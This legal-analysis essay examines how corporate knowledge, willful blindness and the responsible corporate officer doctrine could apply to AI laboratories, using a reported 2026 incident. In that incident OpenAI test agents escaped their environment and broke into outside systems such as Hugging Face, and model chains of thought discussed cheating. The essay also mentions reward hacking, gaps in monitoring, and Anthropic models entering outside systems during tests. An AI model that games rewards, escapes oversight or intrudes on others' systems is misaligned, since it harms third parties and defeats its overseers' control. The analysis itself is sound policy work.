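OpenAI's computers also held records that apparently no employee had read before the intrusion, including chains of thought in which its models wrote about cheating.

Under the Bank of New England instruction, a company's knowledge is the total of what its employees know within the scope of their jobs. The contents of a log count toward that total only once an employee has read it. A prosecutor could not use what OpenAI discovered in August to prove what it knew in July, although the same records could show what it might have found if it had looked.

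Documents still matter as evidence. The First Circuit relied on the bank's branch manual and on the instructions printed on the back of the reporting forms, which the bank had written or supplied for its employees to use. A training log, by contrast, may run to millions of pages that nobody expects to read in full. An alert sent to an engineer's inbox falls between the two, since a jury could infer that the engineer probably opened it.

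The D.C. Circuit left a way around this problem when it said that the government might be able to prove deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard if a contractor's structure had prevented the company from learning that its claims were false. A prosecutor could point out that OpenAI monitored its staff's coding agents much more closely than research runs like the ones in July. But the court was interpreting the False Claims Act's definition of knowledge, and a company may have ordinary reasons for monitoring some systems first. Deliberately avoiding the logs would raise the separate question of willful blindness.

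### Diamantis on obvious conclusions

Diamantis thinks the law has confused information with knowledge. If someone hands you $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96, you have all the information you need to tell whether you have five dollars, but you do not know until you add it up. (You have $4.94.)

Diamantis applies the same point to a bank. One teller knows that a customer withdrew $5,500. A teller at another branch knows that a customer, who happens to be the same man, also withdrew $5,500. A third employee knows that the bank must report withdrawals totalling more than $10,000. Pooling these facts is not enough for the bank to know that it must file a report, because someone still has to match the customers and add up the withdrawals. He argues that courts using the collective knowledge doctrine have treated companies, without saying so, as knowing every conclusion that follows from their employees'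 knowledge, although no person or company knows everything that follows from what they know.

Diamantis's functional account would treat a company as knowing what its employees know, along with any conclusions that are not too distant from it. Distance depends on effort and obviousness. Effort is what it would take this company to design and run a system that put an employee in a position to draw the conclusion. Obviousness is the proportion of comparable companies that have such a system. Diamantis wants a high standard so that the law does not treat carelessness as knowledge. The conclusion should take relatively little effort to draw, and a large majority of similar companies should have been able to draw it.

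It seems OpenAI could have reached some conclusions with little effort. Telling the person who approved the restart about the message board and the internet access might have taken one email. Reviewing millions of training records would have taken much more work. It is less clear how obvious the conclusions were. Anthropic's models also entered outside systems during tests, which suggests that at least one close competitor did not have a reliable way of noticing escapes either.

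A weakness of this test is that if every laboratory monitors its agents badly, few conclusions are obvious and the law treats them all as knowing less. Diamantis answers that regulators can raise industry standards and that cheaper technology will reduce the effort involved. Once most laboratories have monitoring like OpenAI's improved system, it will be easier to say that a company knew what such a system would have shown.

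The account would be of limited help with unread logs, because it starts from facts that employees know and adds conclusions, and nobody knows what is in a log that nobody has opened. A prosecutor would have to start with something a person did notice, such as the alert of 27 June, and argue that the rest followed from it with little effort. The account also raises a problem of fair warning, because a company could not be sure in advance how much effort a court would expect. No American court has adopted the test for criminal cases.

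### Systems that reveal a purpose

Elise Bant, an Australian law professor, proposes looking for a company's state of mind in how it operates. Under her theory of systems intentionality, a company's policies, practices and procedures are evidence of what it intends and, in a sense, are the intention itself. Because a system is a way of getting something done, a court can ask what it is for and what it regularly produces. Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, places Bant among scholars who see databases and algorithms as parts of a company's mind rather than mere tools.

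The High Court of Australia considered a company's systems in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024), a civil consumer-protection case. Productivity Partners ran a college whose students could pay their fees with government loans. Recruiters had a financial incentive to sign up people who were unsuitable or did not understand that they were taking on debt. The college therefore called new recruits to check that they wanted to enrol, and withdrew inactive students before they became liable for the fees. When its income fell, it dropped both safeguards. The Court unanimously upheld findings that the college had acted unconscionably and that a senior executive, Blake Wills, was knowingly involved. Some judges drew on Bant's work.

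Like the college, OpenAI switched off a safeguard whose purpose it understood, but it did so inside what it believed was a sealed test, whereas the college was dealing with real students. The decision would be more relevant to a company that removed safeguards from a product already in use because they were driving customers away. It is also a limited test of Bant's theory, since Wills knew what the changes would do and the court did not have to find a company guilty when no individual was.

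For trained behaviour, her approach has the same limit as inferring intent from a reward function. It is persuasive once a company has noticed that its scoring system rewards cheating and has left it unchanged, but much less persuasive before the company notices.

### Knowledge as a number

Perrier proposes to measure corporate knowledge by how quickly and reliably a company can find something out. The unit of measurement is a "pipeline", which means any procedure for establishing a fact, such as searching a company's emails and then checking the results. Its score is

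s = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

Here T is the expected time the procedure takes, τ is a reference time that depends on the context, and ε is the total error rate. If the company can make mistakes in finding documents, in generating an answer from them and in checking it, the total error is

ε = 1 − (1 − ε₁)(1 − ε₂)(1 − ε₃)

assuming the three kinds of mistake are independent. The company's score for a fact is the highest that any of its available pipelines achieves, and the law would set a threshold for knowledge.

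Suppose a laboratory could search its logs for unauthorised internet use in two hours. The search misses 10% of cases, the check is wrong 5% of the time and no step generates new text. The total error is 1 − 0.90 × 0.95, or 14.5%. With a reference time of 24 hours, the score is 0.855 ÷ 1.083, or about 0.79. If the threshold is 0.7, the fact was within the laboratory's reach.

Perrier then connects the score to familiar legal categories:

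- A company has actual knowledge if it has run a sufficiently good pipeline.
- It has constructive knowledge, meaning that it ought to have known, if such a pipeline was available but it did not use it.
- It is willfully blind if it was aware that the fact was highly probable, had a very cheap and accurate way to confirm it (a score close to 1), and deliberately chose not to.

One of Perrier's examples of willful blindness is a drug company whose data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect. A simple test would confirm or rule out the side effect, but her manager tells her not to run it because he fears losing regulatory approval.

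Unlike the American doctrine, this approach includes unread logs, because it counts what the company could find as well as what people have read. But a log that nobody searched would usually establish only constructive knowledge, which is not enough for an offence that requires actual knowledge.

The scores are also less objective than they look. If the reference time in the laboratory example were four hours instead of 24, the same logs and search would score 0.57, and the fact would no longer count as known. In Perrier's own simulation, two imaginary companies searched 62 invented documents, with the threshold set at 0.7. On one question, the older system found everything it needed without error in 5.9 seconds and scored 0.63, while the newer one took 2.06 seconds and scored 0.83. Taken literally, this means the company with the older system did not know a fact it had just correctly established,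 because its search took about four seconds longer.

The method might still be useful as evidence. An expert could testify that a company could have searched its logs in two hours with a known error rate, and jurors could understand this without a threshold. But to prove willful blindness, the prosecutor would also have to show that somebody suspected what the search would find and decided not to run it.

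## Willful blindness and the decision not to test

Someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it can be guilty of a crime that requires knowledge. Lawyers call this willful blindness, deliberate ignorance or conscious avoidance. English courts recognised the doctrine by about 1860, and in 1882 an American judge told a jury it was a "great misapprehension" to think that people could close their eyes to information and then plead ignorance. A prosecutor could use the doctrine against an AI company by presenting its decision not to run an evaluation as proof of knowledge.

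### From a secret compartment to a deep fryer

Charles Jewell drove a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that he had not known the marijuana was there. A jury could have believed him and still concluded that he knew about the compartment, suspected what it held, and avoided looking so that he could deny responsibility if officers found the drugs. The trial judge told jurors they could convict if his ignorance resulted entirely from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth".

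In *U.S. v. Jewell*, the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction. Browning (1976), writing for the majority, reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as culpable as knowledge, and that people commonly say they "know" things they are less than certain of. He relied on the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. Later courts required both awareness of a high probability, which the trial judge's instruction had not mentioned, and deliberate avoidance, which the Code's definition does not mention.

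The Supreme Court adopted a two-part test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a civil case. SEB held an American patent on a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one of SEB's fryers, copied everything except its cosmetic features, and sold the copies to one of SEB's American competitors. SEB had to prove that Pentalpha knew the sales infringed a patent, and Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until SEB sued the competitor.

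According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, a person is willfully blind only if he himself thought the fact highly probable and took "deliberate actions to avoid learning" of it. The Court distinguished this from negligence and from recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk. The lower court had ruled for SEB because Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a "known risk" that a patent existed. The Supreme Court thought this standard too weak on both requirements, because a known risk need not be a high probability and a person can be indifferent without actively trying to stay ignorant.

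SEB won anyway, because the Court thought a jury could easily have found both parts. Pentalpha had researched the market and copied a superior product whose sales were growing, which suggested it believed the design was valuable and probably patented. It had also chosen to copy a fryer made for sale abroad, and its chief executive, John Sham, who held many American patents, knew that such products usually carry no American patent markings. Most tellingly, Pentalpha hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him it had copied SEB's fryer. The Court could think of no motive for this except to create a "claim of plausible deniability".

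Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had also dissented in *Jewell* as an appeal judge, was the only dissenter. He thought courts should not replace the knowledge a statute requires with another state of mind, even an equally blameworthy one. He also pointed out that people can believe something is highly probable and still conclude it is false. The Ninth Circuit's current model jury instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, partly meets this objection by excluding defendants who actually believed the fact was untrue, or who were "simply negligent, careless, or foolish". The prosecution need not prove that the defendant's motive for staying ignorant was to have a defence, so a manager who cancelled a test to protect a launch date could still be willfully blind.

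### Avoidance and indifference

The second part of the test is hard to apply when the defendant did nothing. In 1999 L.E. Myers, a large electrical contractor, sent an apprentice named Blake Lane up a transmission tower near Chicago. The tower had a "static" wire, which normally carries no current, but the power company had electrified this one to run warning lights for aircraft. Lane touched it and died. A jury convicted L.E. Myers of willfully breaking safety rules, and the judge fined it $500,000.

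In *United States of America v. L.E. Myers Company*, the company's employees said they had never heard of a live static wire, but admitted that they could have spotted a telltale insulator if they had looked. Writing for the Seventh Circuit, Sykes (2009) reversed the conviction and ordered a new trial, partly because the evidence showed deliberate indifference and a lack of curiosity, but not the deliberate avoidance that willful blindness requires.

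The same court has since upheld a conviction that rested largely on questions the defendant did not ask. Carrie Musselman, a chiropractor in Illinois, billed Medicare for a pain-relief device that her staff stuck to patients' ears, using a code for surgical implants. Medicare paid about $6,500 for each device, which cost her $500 or less. Six employees questioned the code. She consulted the manufacturer, who referred her to a consultant working for his company, and that consultant approved the code. The opinion in Law.co's *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (2026) holds that defendants cannot protect themselves with steps that are "obviously not going to produce real answers". She could have asked Medicare or an independent expert. The court also held that some people, including the owner of a medical practice, have a heightened obligation to inquire when they see warning signs.

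A prosecutor could argue that the head of safety at an AI laboratory has a similar obligation. This argument would extend the rule to a new industry, and the trial judge considered even Musselman's case a close call. The court also accepts that defendants need not make every possible inquiry.

*L.E. Myers* also limits whose suspicions count. The court held that a company knows of a hazard only if the employee who learns of it has a duty to report or deal with it. An engineer who runs safety evaluations would normally qualify, but a salesperson who hears a rumour probably would not. Willful blindness is also harder to prove if the engineer suspects a problem and a manager who has not heard about it cancels the test to save money. Neither of them has both suspected the problem and avoided confirming it, so a prosecutor would have to combine their states of mind, which courts have mostly refused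 to do.

### Four decisions in model development

A laboratory can avoid learning about a model's behaviour in several ways, most of which also have ordinary explanations. The table gives examples of the evidence the prosecution and the defence might offer.

| Decision | Evidence of belief in a high probability | Evidence of deliberate avoidance | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping an evaluation | An engineer tells the manager that the model is almost certainly attacking outside systems, and the manager agrees. | The manager cancels the planned test and writes that the company is better off without the result. | The test was unreliable, or staff thought other dangers more urgent. |
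| Narrowing an evaluation | Early trials show the harm in one kind of task. | Someone removes those tasks because of what they are likely to show. | The tasks were faulty, or another team was testing them. |
| Leaving logs unread | A sample or an alert points strongly to the harm. | A manager tells staff not to open the remaining logs, or turns off the alerts. | There were too many logs to read, and staff trusted an automatic monitor. |
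| Ending an inquiry early | The interim findings leave one likely explanation. | A manager closes the inquiry just before the step that would confirm it. | Investigators honestly thought they had found and fixed the cause. |

A skipped test is usually weak evidence by itself, because no laboratory can run every test and willful blindness under *L.E. Myers* requires more than a failure to look. The reason for skipping it matters more. Perrier imagines a financial firm whose regulator has warned it about transactions that suggest sanctions evasion. A search of its records would take seconds, but a senior manager tells staff to run no new searches until the next scheduled audit. The order is good evidence of avoidance because the manager had been warned and the search was so quick. An AI evaluation that took weeks and gave uncertain results would be easier to put off innocently.

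Pentalpha's patent search is the closest precedent for a narrowed evaluation. The company paid for a real search but withheld the fact that would have made it useful. A laboratory might do the same if it hired outside testers without telling them that its agents had already escaped once. OpenAI's use of ExploitGym, which did not measure attacks outside the assigned task, would be evidence of willful blindness only if there were some sign that staff expected such attacks and left them out for that reason.

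Charles Yi's conviction bears directly on logs that a company holds but does not read. Yi ran a property company and bought a complex of 204 flats in 2004. Two witnesses said he remarked during a visit that the ceilings probably contained asbestos, and his project manager testified to giving him a binder that included test results confirming it. Yi turned down a $437,000 bid to remove the asbestos safely and later had workers scrape the ceilings without proper protection. He testified that he had never read the reports and that a manager had told him a later test was negative. *United States v. Charles Yi* (Goodwin, 2013) upheld his conviction because jurors could infer a deliberate pattern of not reading documents. They did not have to believe that he was too busy or had trusted his staff.

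In 2001 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio wanted to postpone an inspection for cracks in the 69 nozzles on its reactor's steel lid. David Geisen, an engineering manager there, told the regulator that earlier inspections had covered the whole lid. The plant's own videos could confirm that only 28 nozzles were free of suspicious deposits in 1996, 18 in 1998 and five in 2000. Geisen told a company investigator that he had watched the videos while preparing for the regulator, but at trial he said he had not watched them until he showed them to the regulator's staff. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2011) argues that jurors could convict him either way, because he either had watched the videos and knew his statements were false, or had not watched them but had strong reasons to suspect it and avoided asking. The next inspection found five cracked nozzles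 and a large hole in the lid.

The binder and the videos were small and concerned one question, whereas OpenAI had millions of training records that covered many. Nothing in its account shows that anyone expected to find an attack in those records and chose not to look. Its responders also have a plausible explanation for ending their July inquiry, which is that they believed their repairs had solved the problem. If they honestly believed this, they were not willfully blind, although a jury would not have to accept their word. That conclusion would change if one of them had written that the agents had probably attacked outsiders too and that nobody should check.

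### Tendencies and unimagined harms

One look or one laboratory test can settle whether a car contains marijuana or a ceiling contains asbestos. An evaluation of a model measures how often the model does something, which makes it easy to confuse the probability that the model has the tendency at all with how often the tendency produces harm.

Suppose a manager is 90% sure that a model has a tendency to break into outside systems, and thinks that a model with this tendency would do so in one run in 1,000. By her estimates, the chance of a break-in on the next run is 0.9 × 0.001, or about one in 1,100. If she cancels a test to avoid finding out whether the model has the tendency, a jury could treat her as knowing that it does. But the jury could not treat her as knowing that the next run will end in a break-in, because she thinks that very unlikely and the test would not have shown what would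 happen in that run.

The result also depends on how specifically the prosecutor describes the suspected fact. Reward hacking is so common that almost any developer believes it highly probable that its model cheats somehow. That belief is too general to prove much. A belief that "this model steals passwords to reach other companies' servers" would be more useful to a prosecutor, but fewer people are likely to have held it before the test.

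The first part of the test fails if nobody imagined the harm. L.E. Myers's crew did not suspect that the wire was live, and a developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code before anyone had published the danger would have been in a similar position. The test concerns what the defendant actually believed, so a prosecutor cannot meet it by showing that a more careful person would have suspected something. Willful blindness also cannot supply the intention that the federal hacking statute requires, even if a manager deliberately avoided learning that her AI agents had escaped.

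### The incentive not to test

A company that fears prosecution has a reason to test its models less. Just Security's guide suggests that a technology company's liability may depend on how predictable a specific harm was and how the company responded to warning signs. Two laboratories might release identical models with a harmful tendency. One measures the harm, records a failure rate of 3% and releases the model unchanged. The other never runs the test and suspects nothing. In a criminal case, the first laboratory has created evidence against itself, while the second can say it was at worst careless.

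Willful blindness weakens the incentive to avoid testing most for companies that have already begun testing. Once the first results point strongly to a problem, refusing to run the next test becomes legally risky. A lawyer concerned only with criminal exposure might therefore advise against the first test, because there may be no suspicion to prove before it is run.

Alexander Sarch, who co-wrote *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* with Ryan Abbott, replies on moral grounds in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019). He argues that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge when the person breaches a sufficiently serious duty to find out before acting, but not in every case. This helps with the example in Kennedy's dissent of a defence lawyer who avoids learning whether a client is lying, because the lawyer may have a good professional reason not to ask. A laboratory about to release a powerful model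 has much less excuse, particularly if a test is cheap and outsiders cannot run it before release.

Sarch's argument gives a good reason to punish a developer who suspects a serious danger and refuses to check. It gives less reason to punish one who never suspected anything, because failing to inquire can be negligent without being as bad as knowing. It also depends on a duty to inquire, and the law does not impose a general one. The heightened obligation in *Musselman* is similar to Sarch's duty, but the court used it to decide whether jurors could infer that the defendant had avoided learning of the fraud. The jurors still had to find that she believed the fraud was highly probable.

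Legislatures can create the duty directly by requiring tests, so that a company that doesn't test breaks the law regardless of what it suspected. Another way is to require companies to report what they have tested, as in Geisen's case. The nuclear regulator required plants to describe their past inspections in sworn statements, and Geisen was charged over what he had said about the inspections. Prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew the nozzles were cracked. An AI company that had to describe its evaluations to a regulator would also find it hard to plead ignorance, because it is much easier for a company to know what it has tested than what its model will do.

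Ignorance also gives less protection where an offence requires a lower mental state. *United States v. Blankenship* (Justia, 2017) concerned a former coal company chief executive convicted of breaking mine-safety laws after an accident killed 29 miners. The appeal court held that reckless disregard could satisfy the requirement that he acted "willfully". A prosecutor in such a case need not show that the executive took steps to avoid the truth, though recklessness still normally requires awareness of a risk.

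Companies also have reasons to test. They need to know what their models can do to sell them, and a company that finds a danger and fixes it is in a better position than one that never looked. Prosecutors may also give it credit for a good compliance programme. These reasons are weakest when a test is likely to reveal a harm the company could not fix without delaying or abandoning a profitable model. For offences that require knowledge, most of the incentive to avoid that first test probably remains unless a law requires the company to run it.

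## The responsible corporate officer doctrine

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive's ignorance is no defence to a small group of American crimes. If a company ships contaminated food or mislabelled drugs, a court can convict a senior manager who took no part in the shipment and knew nothing about it, as long as the manager had the power to prevent it. If the doctrine applied to AI laboratories, their executives would have much less to gain from leaving a model untested.

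### Dotterweich and Park

Buffalo Pharmacal bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them to other states. The government charged the company and its president, Dotterweich, with shipping misbranded drugs twice and an adulterated drug once. Nobody claimed he knew about the adulterated drug. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, and the trial court fined him $500 on each count and put him on probation for 60 days. An appeals court reversed the conviction because it thought the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act normally applied only to the company.

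In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court reinstated Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act does not require "awareness of some wrongdoing" and covers everyone with "a responsible share" in the illegal shipment. He admitted that this could be hard on some defendants, but said Congress had preferred to put the risk on people who could at least find out about the danger rather than on a public that could not. He declined to say which employees have a responsible share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy wrote for the dissenters that guilt is personal, and that courts should not extend it to someone who neither took part nor knew unless Congress has clearly told them to.

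John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors spent 12 days at the Baltimore warehouse, where they found rat and mouse droppings and a chewed bale of lime Jello. The agency wrote to Park again in January 1972. By March conditions had improved, but inspectors still found signs of rodents and some contaminated food. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial, where the jury convicted him on all five counts and the court fined him $50 for each.

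Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". When the January letter arrived, he had asked the vice president for legal affairs about it and learned that the head of the Baltimore division was already dealing with the problem. He said he did not think he could have done anything more constructive. Under cross-examination, he admitted that mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, and that the Baltimore problem showed his system "wasn't working perfectly".

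In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Chief Justice Burger wrote that responsible officers must find and correct violations and, above all, set up measures to prevent them. The prosecution must show that the officer had the authority and responsibility to prevent or correct the violation and failed to do so, not merely that the officer held the title of president.

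The Act does not require what is "objectively impossible", so an officer can argue that he was "powerless" to prevent or correct the violation. He must produce some evidence of this, but the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. Park's lawyer did not ask the judge to instruct the jury on this defence. The instruction might not have helped, because the Court remarked that Park might have been able to keep 16 warehouses clean even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops.

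The 1970 letter mattered because it showed that Park had reason to distrust his subordinates' work before the inspectors went to Baltimore. Justice Stewart, dissenting, thought the majority had described a negligence standard, and he agreed with it. He objected that the trial judge had told the jurors little more than to find Park guilty if they thought he was responsible.

### Three months for contaminated eggs

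Neither Dotterweich nor Park went to prison, but Jack DeCoster and his son Peter received prison sentences. Jack owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and Peter was its chief operating officer. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 56,000 Americans fell ill with salmonella in 2010 after eating contaminated eggs, and officials traced the outbreak to Quality Egg. FDA inspectors found live and dead rodents around the hens and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters.

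Since 2006, some tests of the company's hens and barns had come back positive for salmonella, and positive results had become more frequent. The DeCosters hired consultants and took some precautions. But apart from one test in April 2009, which was negative, they did not test the eggs or keep any off the market until a federal safety rule took effect in July 2010. The government accepted that neither man knew the eggs were contaminated when the company shipped them. Both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible corporate officers. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

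The DeCosters appealed, arguing that prison would violate their right to due process because they had not personally done anything wrong and had not known about the contamination. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief supporting them, which said that due process forbids prison for a strict liability offence (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster*).

In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld the sentences by two votes to one. Judge Murphy wrote that the law punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees had done. She added that a public welfare offence, meaning a regulatory crime that protects health or safety, need not require a guilty mind if the penalty is relatively small and the conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation. In her view, three months for a misdemeanour met both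 conditions. She also cited a 1943 decision that upheld the same sentence for another company president who had sold adulterated eggs.

Judge Gruender agreed with the result only because the trial judge had found the DeCosters negligent. He thought jailing people purely for their subordinates' violations would raise serious due-process concerns. Judge Beam, dissenting, thought the sentences unconstitutional because the DeCosters had no guilty mind. Two of the three judges therefore doubted that the government could jail an executive who was not at fault, so the case supports jailing careless executives much more strongly than blameless ones.

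The DeCosters knew that their barns kept testing positive, but not that the eggs they were shipping were contaminated. In the terms used for AI models, they knew of a tendency but not of the particular harmful act. This made no difference to their guilt because their offence did not require knowledge of the act. If it had, they could have been acquitted.

### Offences that require knowledge

The responsible corporate officer doctrine has its full force only when the underlying offence requires no guilty mind. Even under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a first offence is a felony only if the defendant intended to defraud or mislead consumers or the FDA, according to the legal blog Subject to Inquiry (2025). A prosecutor cannot prove that intent from an executive's position alone.

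Eugene D'Allesandro owned and ran a small waste company whose employees took soil contaminated with toluene, a solvent, to a site that had no permit for it. Federal law makes it a crime to "knowingly" transport hazardous waste to such a site. In *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co* (First Circuit, 1991), the prosecutor admitted having no direct evidence that D'Allesandro knew about these shipments, but a consultant had warned him twice about similar soil from other customers. The trial judge told jurors they could find that he knew if he was an officer directly responsible for the work and "must have known or believed" that illegal activity of this type had occurred.

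That instruction let the jury convict D'Allesandro by treating his knowledge of similar shipments as knowledge of these ones. The First Circuit rejected it. LexPlug's case summary, *United States v. MacDonald & Watson Waste Oil Co*, explains that jurors may treat an officer's position and earlier warnings as evidence that he knew, but must still decide whether he did. If an AI executive were charged with a crime that required knowledge of a break-in, proof that she had heard about earlier escapes would help the prosecution but would not be enough by itself.

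The rule in the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Iverson* (1998) is narrower than it can seem. Thomas Iverson founded a chemical company that cleaned used drums and poured the wastewater into the sewer. The sewer authority had refused three times to accept it. Iverson announced his retirement shortly before the company restarted the cleaning in 1992, but he kept giving orders and was sometimes close enough to see and smell the waste. The trial judge sentenced him to a year in custody and fined him $75,000.

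The Clean Water Act applies to "any responsible corporate officer". Iverson argued that this meant only officers who actually controlled the discharges or whose company had formally put them in charge. The court held that authority to control the activity was enough, whether or not the officer used it. But the trial judge had also told the jury to convict under the doctrine only if Iverson knew that employees were discharging pollutants. *Iverson* therefore widens the group of officers who may be guilty without removing the need to prove knowledge. The Ninth Circuit (2015) relied on *Iverson* when a defendant, Caldwell, objected that his assistant, not he, had poured out the waste. Witnesses had testified that Caldwell knew what the waste was.

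### Who could have stopped the agents

Applying the doctrine to the July 2026 intrusion would focus attention on the people at OpenAI who had authority over training models, releasing them or stopping a test. Authority over release matters least here, because the experimental model that did most of the damage was never meant for customers.

OpenAI has not named the people who controlled the tests, but some of its decisions show that someone had control. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff let the test continue in June. They could presumably have stopped it themselves or asked someone who could. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company halted some training after the intrusion, so somebody had authority over that too. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging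 Face Breach*, Sam Altman, the chief executive, talked to TIME about the decision to slow down. That suggests he was involved in the decision, but it does not establish who could have stopped an individual run in July.

Delegating the decision would not necessarily protect a chief executive, since it did not protect Park. Under an offence like the one in *Park*, the prosecution would not have to prove that OpenAI's leaders understood the early warning signs. Their ignorance would still make a jury more sympathetic to them than to Park, who had personally received a warning about Philadelphia. OpenAI's account mentions no similar warning to its chief executive.

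The main obstacle to using the doctrine is that it needs an underlying offence. In *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), Darryl Slabe, a research fellow at ERA Cambridge and former lawyer, argues that no current criminal offence squarely fits the Hugging Face intrusion. The federal hacking statute requires intention, and after *MacDonald & Watson* a prosecutor could hardly rely on an executive's position to establish it. Slabe cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* in support of a new offence, but his would apply to companies and give them a defence if they proved that they took reasonable precautions.

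The doctrine may already apply to some AI executives, because the food and drug Act also covers medical devices. If a company sold diagnostic software that counted as a device and broke the Act's rules, prosecutors could charge the responsible officers without proving that they knew of the violation. The Act would not cover a general-purpose model that breaks into a server. A comparable offence for that case would have to forbid the result itself, such as operating a model that enters other people's computers, regardless of what anyone at the company knew.

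### The powerlessness defence

Suppose Congress created such an offence and prosecutors charged the head of a laboratory. She might argue that no known method reliably removes reward hacking, which OpenAI says affects all current frontier language models. If even the best researchers cannot train the behaviour out of a model, removing it looks "objectively impossible".

The prosecutor could answer that the officer had the power not to run the model. The DeCosters' case supports this answer. Judge Beam thought that salmonella was an inherent problem in large egg farms, and the DeCosters' precautions had failed to get rid of it, but they could have tested the eggs and stopped selling them. The test under *Park* is whether the officer could prevent or correct the violation. If the violation is an intrusion into someone else's computer, a laboratory can prevent it by isolating the model better,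 stopping the run or never starting it, even if the model's tendency to cheat remains.

Taken to its limit, this answer would abolish the defence, because any executive can prevent any violation by closing the business. *Park* quotes an earlier decision which assumes that the accused could usually have prevented the violation with "no more care than society might reasonably expect". A court that followed this passage would ask whether running the model was reasonable given the risk. It seems modest to expect an executive not to run a hacking test without its usual safeguards after agents had already escaped. Expecting executives not to train any advanced model, because all of them sometimes cheat, would be far more demanding, and Congress would probably have to impose that requirement expressly.

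Improvements made after an incident can show that more could have been done to prevent it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary, quotes OpenAI's plans to train agents to ask for clarification or stop safely when a task is impossible. OpenAI also plans to add more graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These plans would weaken a claim that nothing could have been done, but they don't prove that the methods work or that an executive should have known about them in June.

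The defence would be stronger for some employees than others. A head of safety who had asked for the test to stop, but was overruled by the chief executive, could fairly say that she was powerless, while the chief executive could not. One advantage of basing guilt on authority is that a company cannot shift the blame to a safety team that it never allowed to stop anything.

### Jailing executives without personal fault

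Supporters of the doctrine have long argued that fines alone do not deter companies. A House committee considering the 1938 food and drug Act complained that some manufacturers treated the penalties as "a license fee for the conduct of an illegitimate business". Companies can pay fines out of their profits, but executives have to serve prison sentences themselves. The courts have added that the public cannot inspect its own drugs, that executives choose to take these jobs, and that guilty knowledge is very hard to prove inside a large organisation. All these points would apply to AI. The doctrine would also weaken the incentive not to test, since executives could go to prison for problems they failed to discover.

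The objections are mostly about fairness. Murphy's dissent in *Dotterweich* expresses the traditional view that people should answer only for their own wrongs. The Eleventh Circuit, which the DeCosters cited, has said that due process requires more personal blame than a "responsible relation" to the offence before a state may imprison someone. *Dotterweich* also leaves the choice of defendants to the "good sense of prosecutors", which gives executives little warning. Slabe, who wants tougher criminal law for AI companies, opposes strict criminal liability for the companies themselves. He thinks that convicting a company that did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express and could deter useful work.

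Deterrence is also a poor argument for punishing a blameless executive. If she took every reasonable precaution, the threat of prison can change her behaviour only by making her abandon the activity. That might be desirable for an extremely dangerous model, but a legislature could ban the activity directly, which would give clearer warning. The case for prison is much stronger when an executive ignored an easy precaution. Gruender's negligence requirement would still allow prison in that situation, while ensuring that no executive was imprisoned without personal fault.

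In 1948 the Senate voted to limit criminal liability under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act to willful or grossly negligent violations, but House and Senate negotiators removed the change.

### Executive Order 14294

The federal government has recently become less willing to bring such prosecutions. On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed *Executive Order 14294*, which declares strict liability offences "generally disfavored". It directs agencies to consider civil penalties instead, and to concentrate criminal enforcement on people who knew their conduct was unlawful. Agencies had a year to list every regulation that carries a criminal penalty, along with the mental state required for each offence. The order strongly discourages prosecution under any regulation not listed.

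The order does not overturn *Park* or give defendants rights they can enforce in court. The law firm Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025) notes that the order leaves the food and drug Act unchanged but signals more restraint. The firm expected the Justice Department's plan to disband its Consumer Protection Branch to have a similar effect, because the branch had handled many of these misdemeanour cases.

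Agencies published their lists in spring 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) identified 62 offences and set out four factors for deciding whether to prosecute: the harm or risk, the defendant's potential gain, any specialised knowledge, and evidence that the defendant knew of the rule or knew the conduct was unlawful. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) listed 26 offences, including seven strict-liability FDA offences, and promised to evaluate alternatives to strict liability "where appropriate". The Environmental Protection Agency published its list on the same day, according to Liskow & Lewis' *EPA Releases Report on Criminal Regulatory Offenses*, as did two financial regulators, according to Orrick's *CFPB and OCC release lists of criminal regulatory offenses* (2026).

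Three of the Justice Department's four factors could favour prosecuting the head of an AI laboratory, because the model could do serious harm and she is likely to have specialised knowledge and a great deal to gain. The fourth would help an executive who did not know that she was breaking a rule. Under the order, an agency that wanted to create a strict liability crime for AI developers would also have to send the proposal for White House review. But the order exempts regulations related to national security or defence, and a rule on models capable of serious cyberattacks might qualify. The order also does not prevent Congress or a state legislature from creating the offence by statute.

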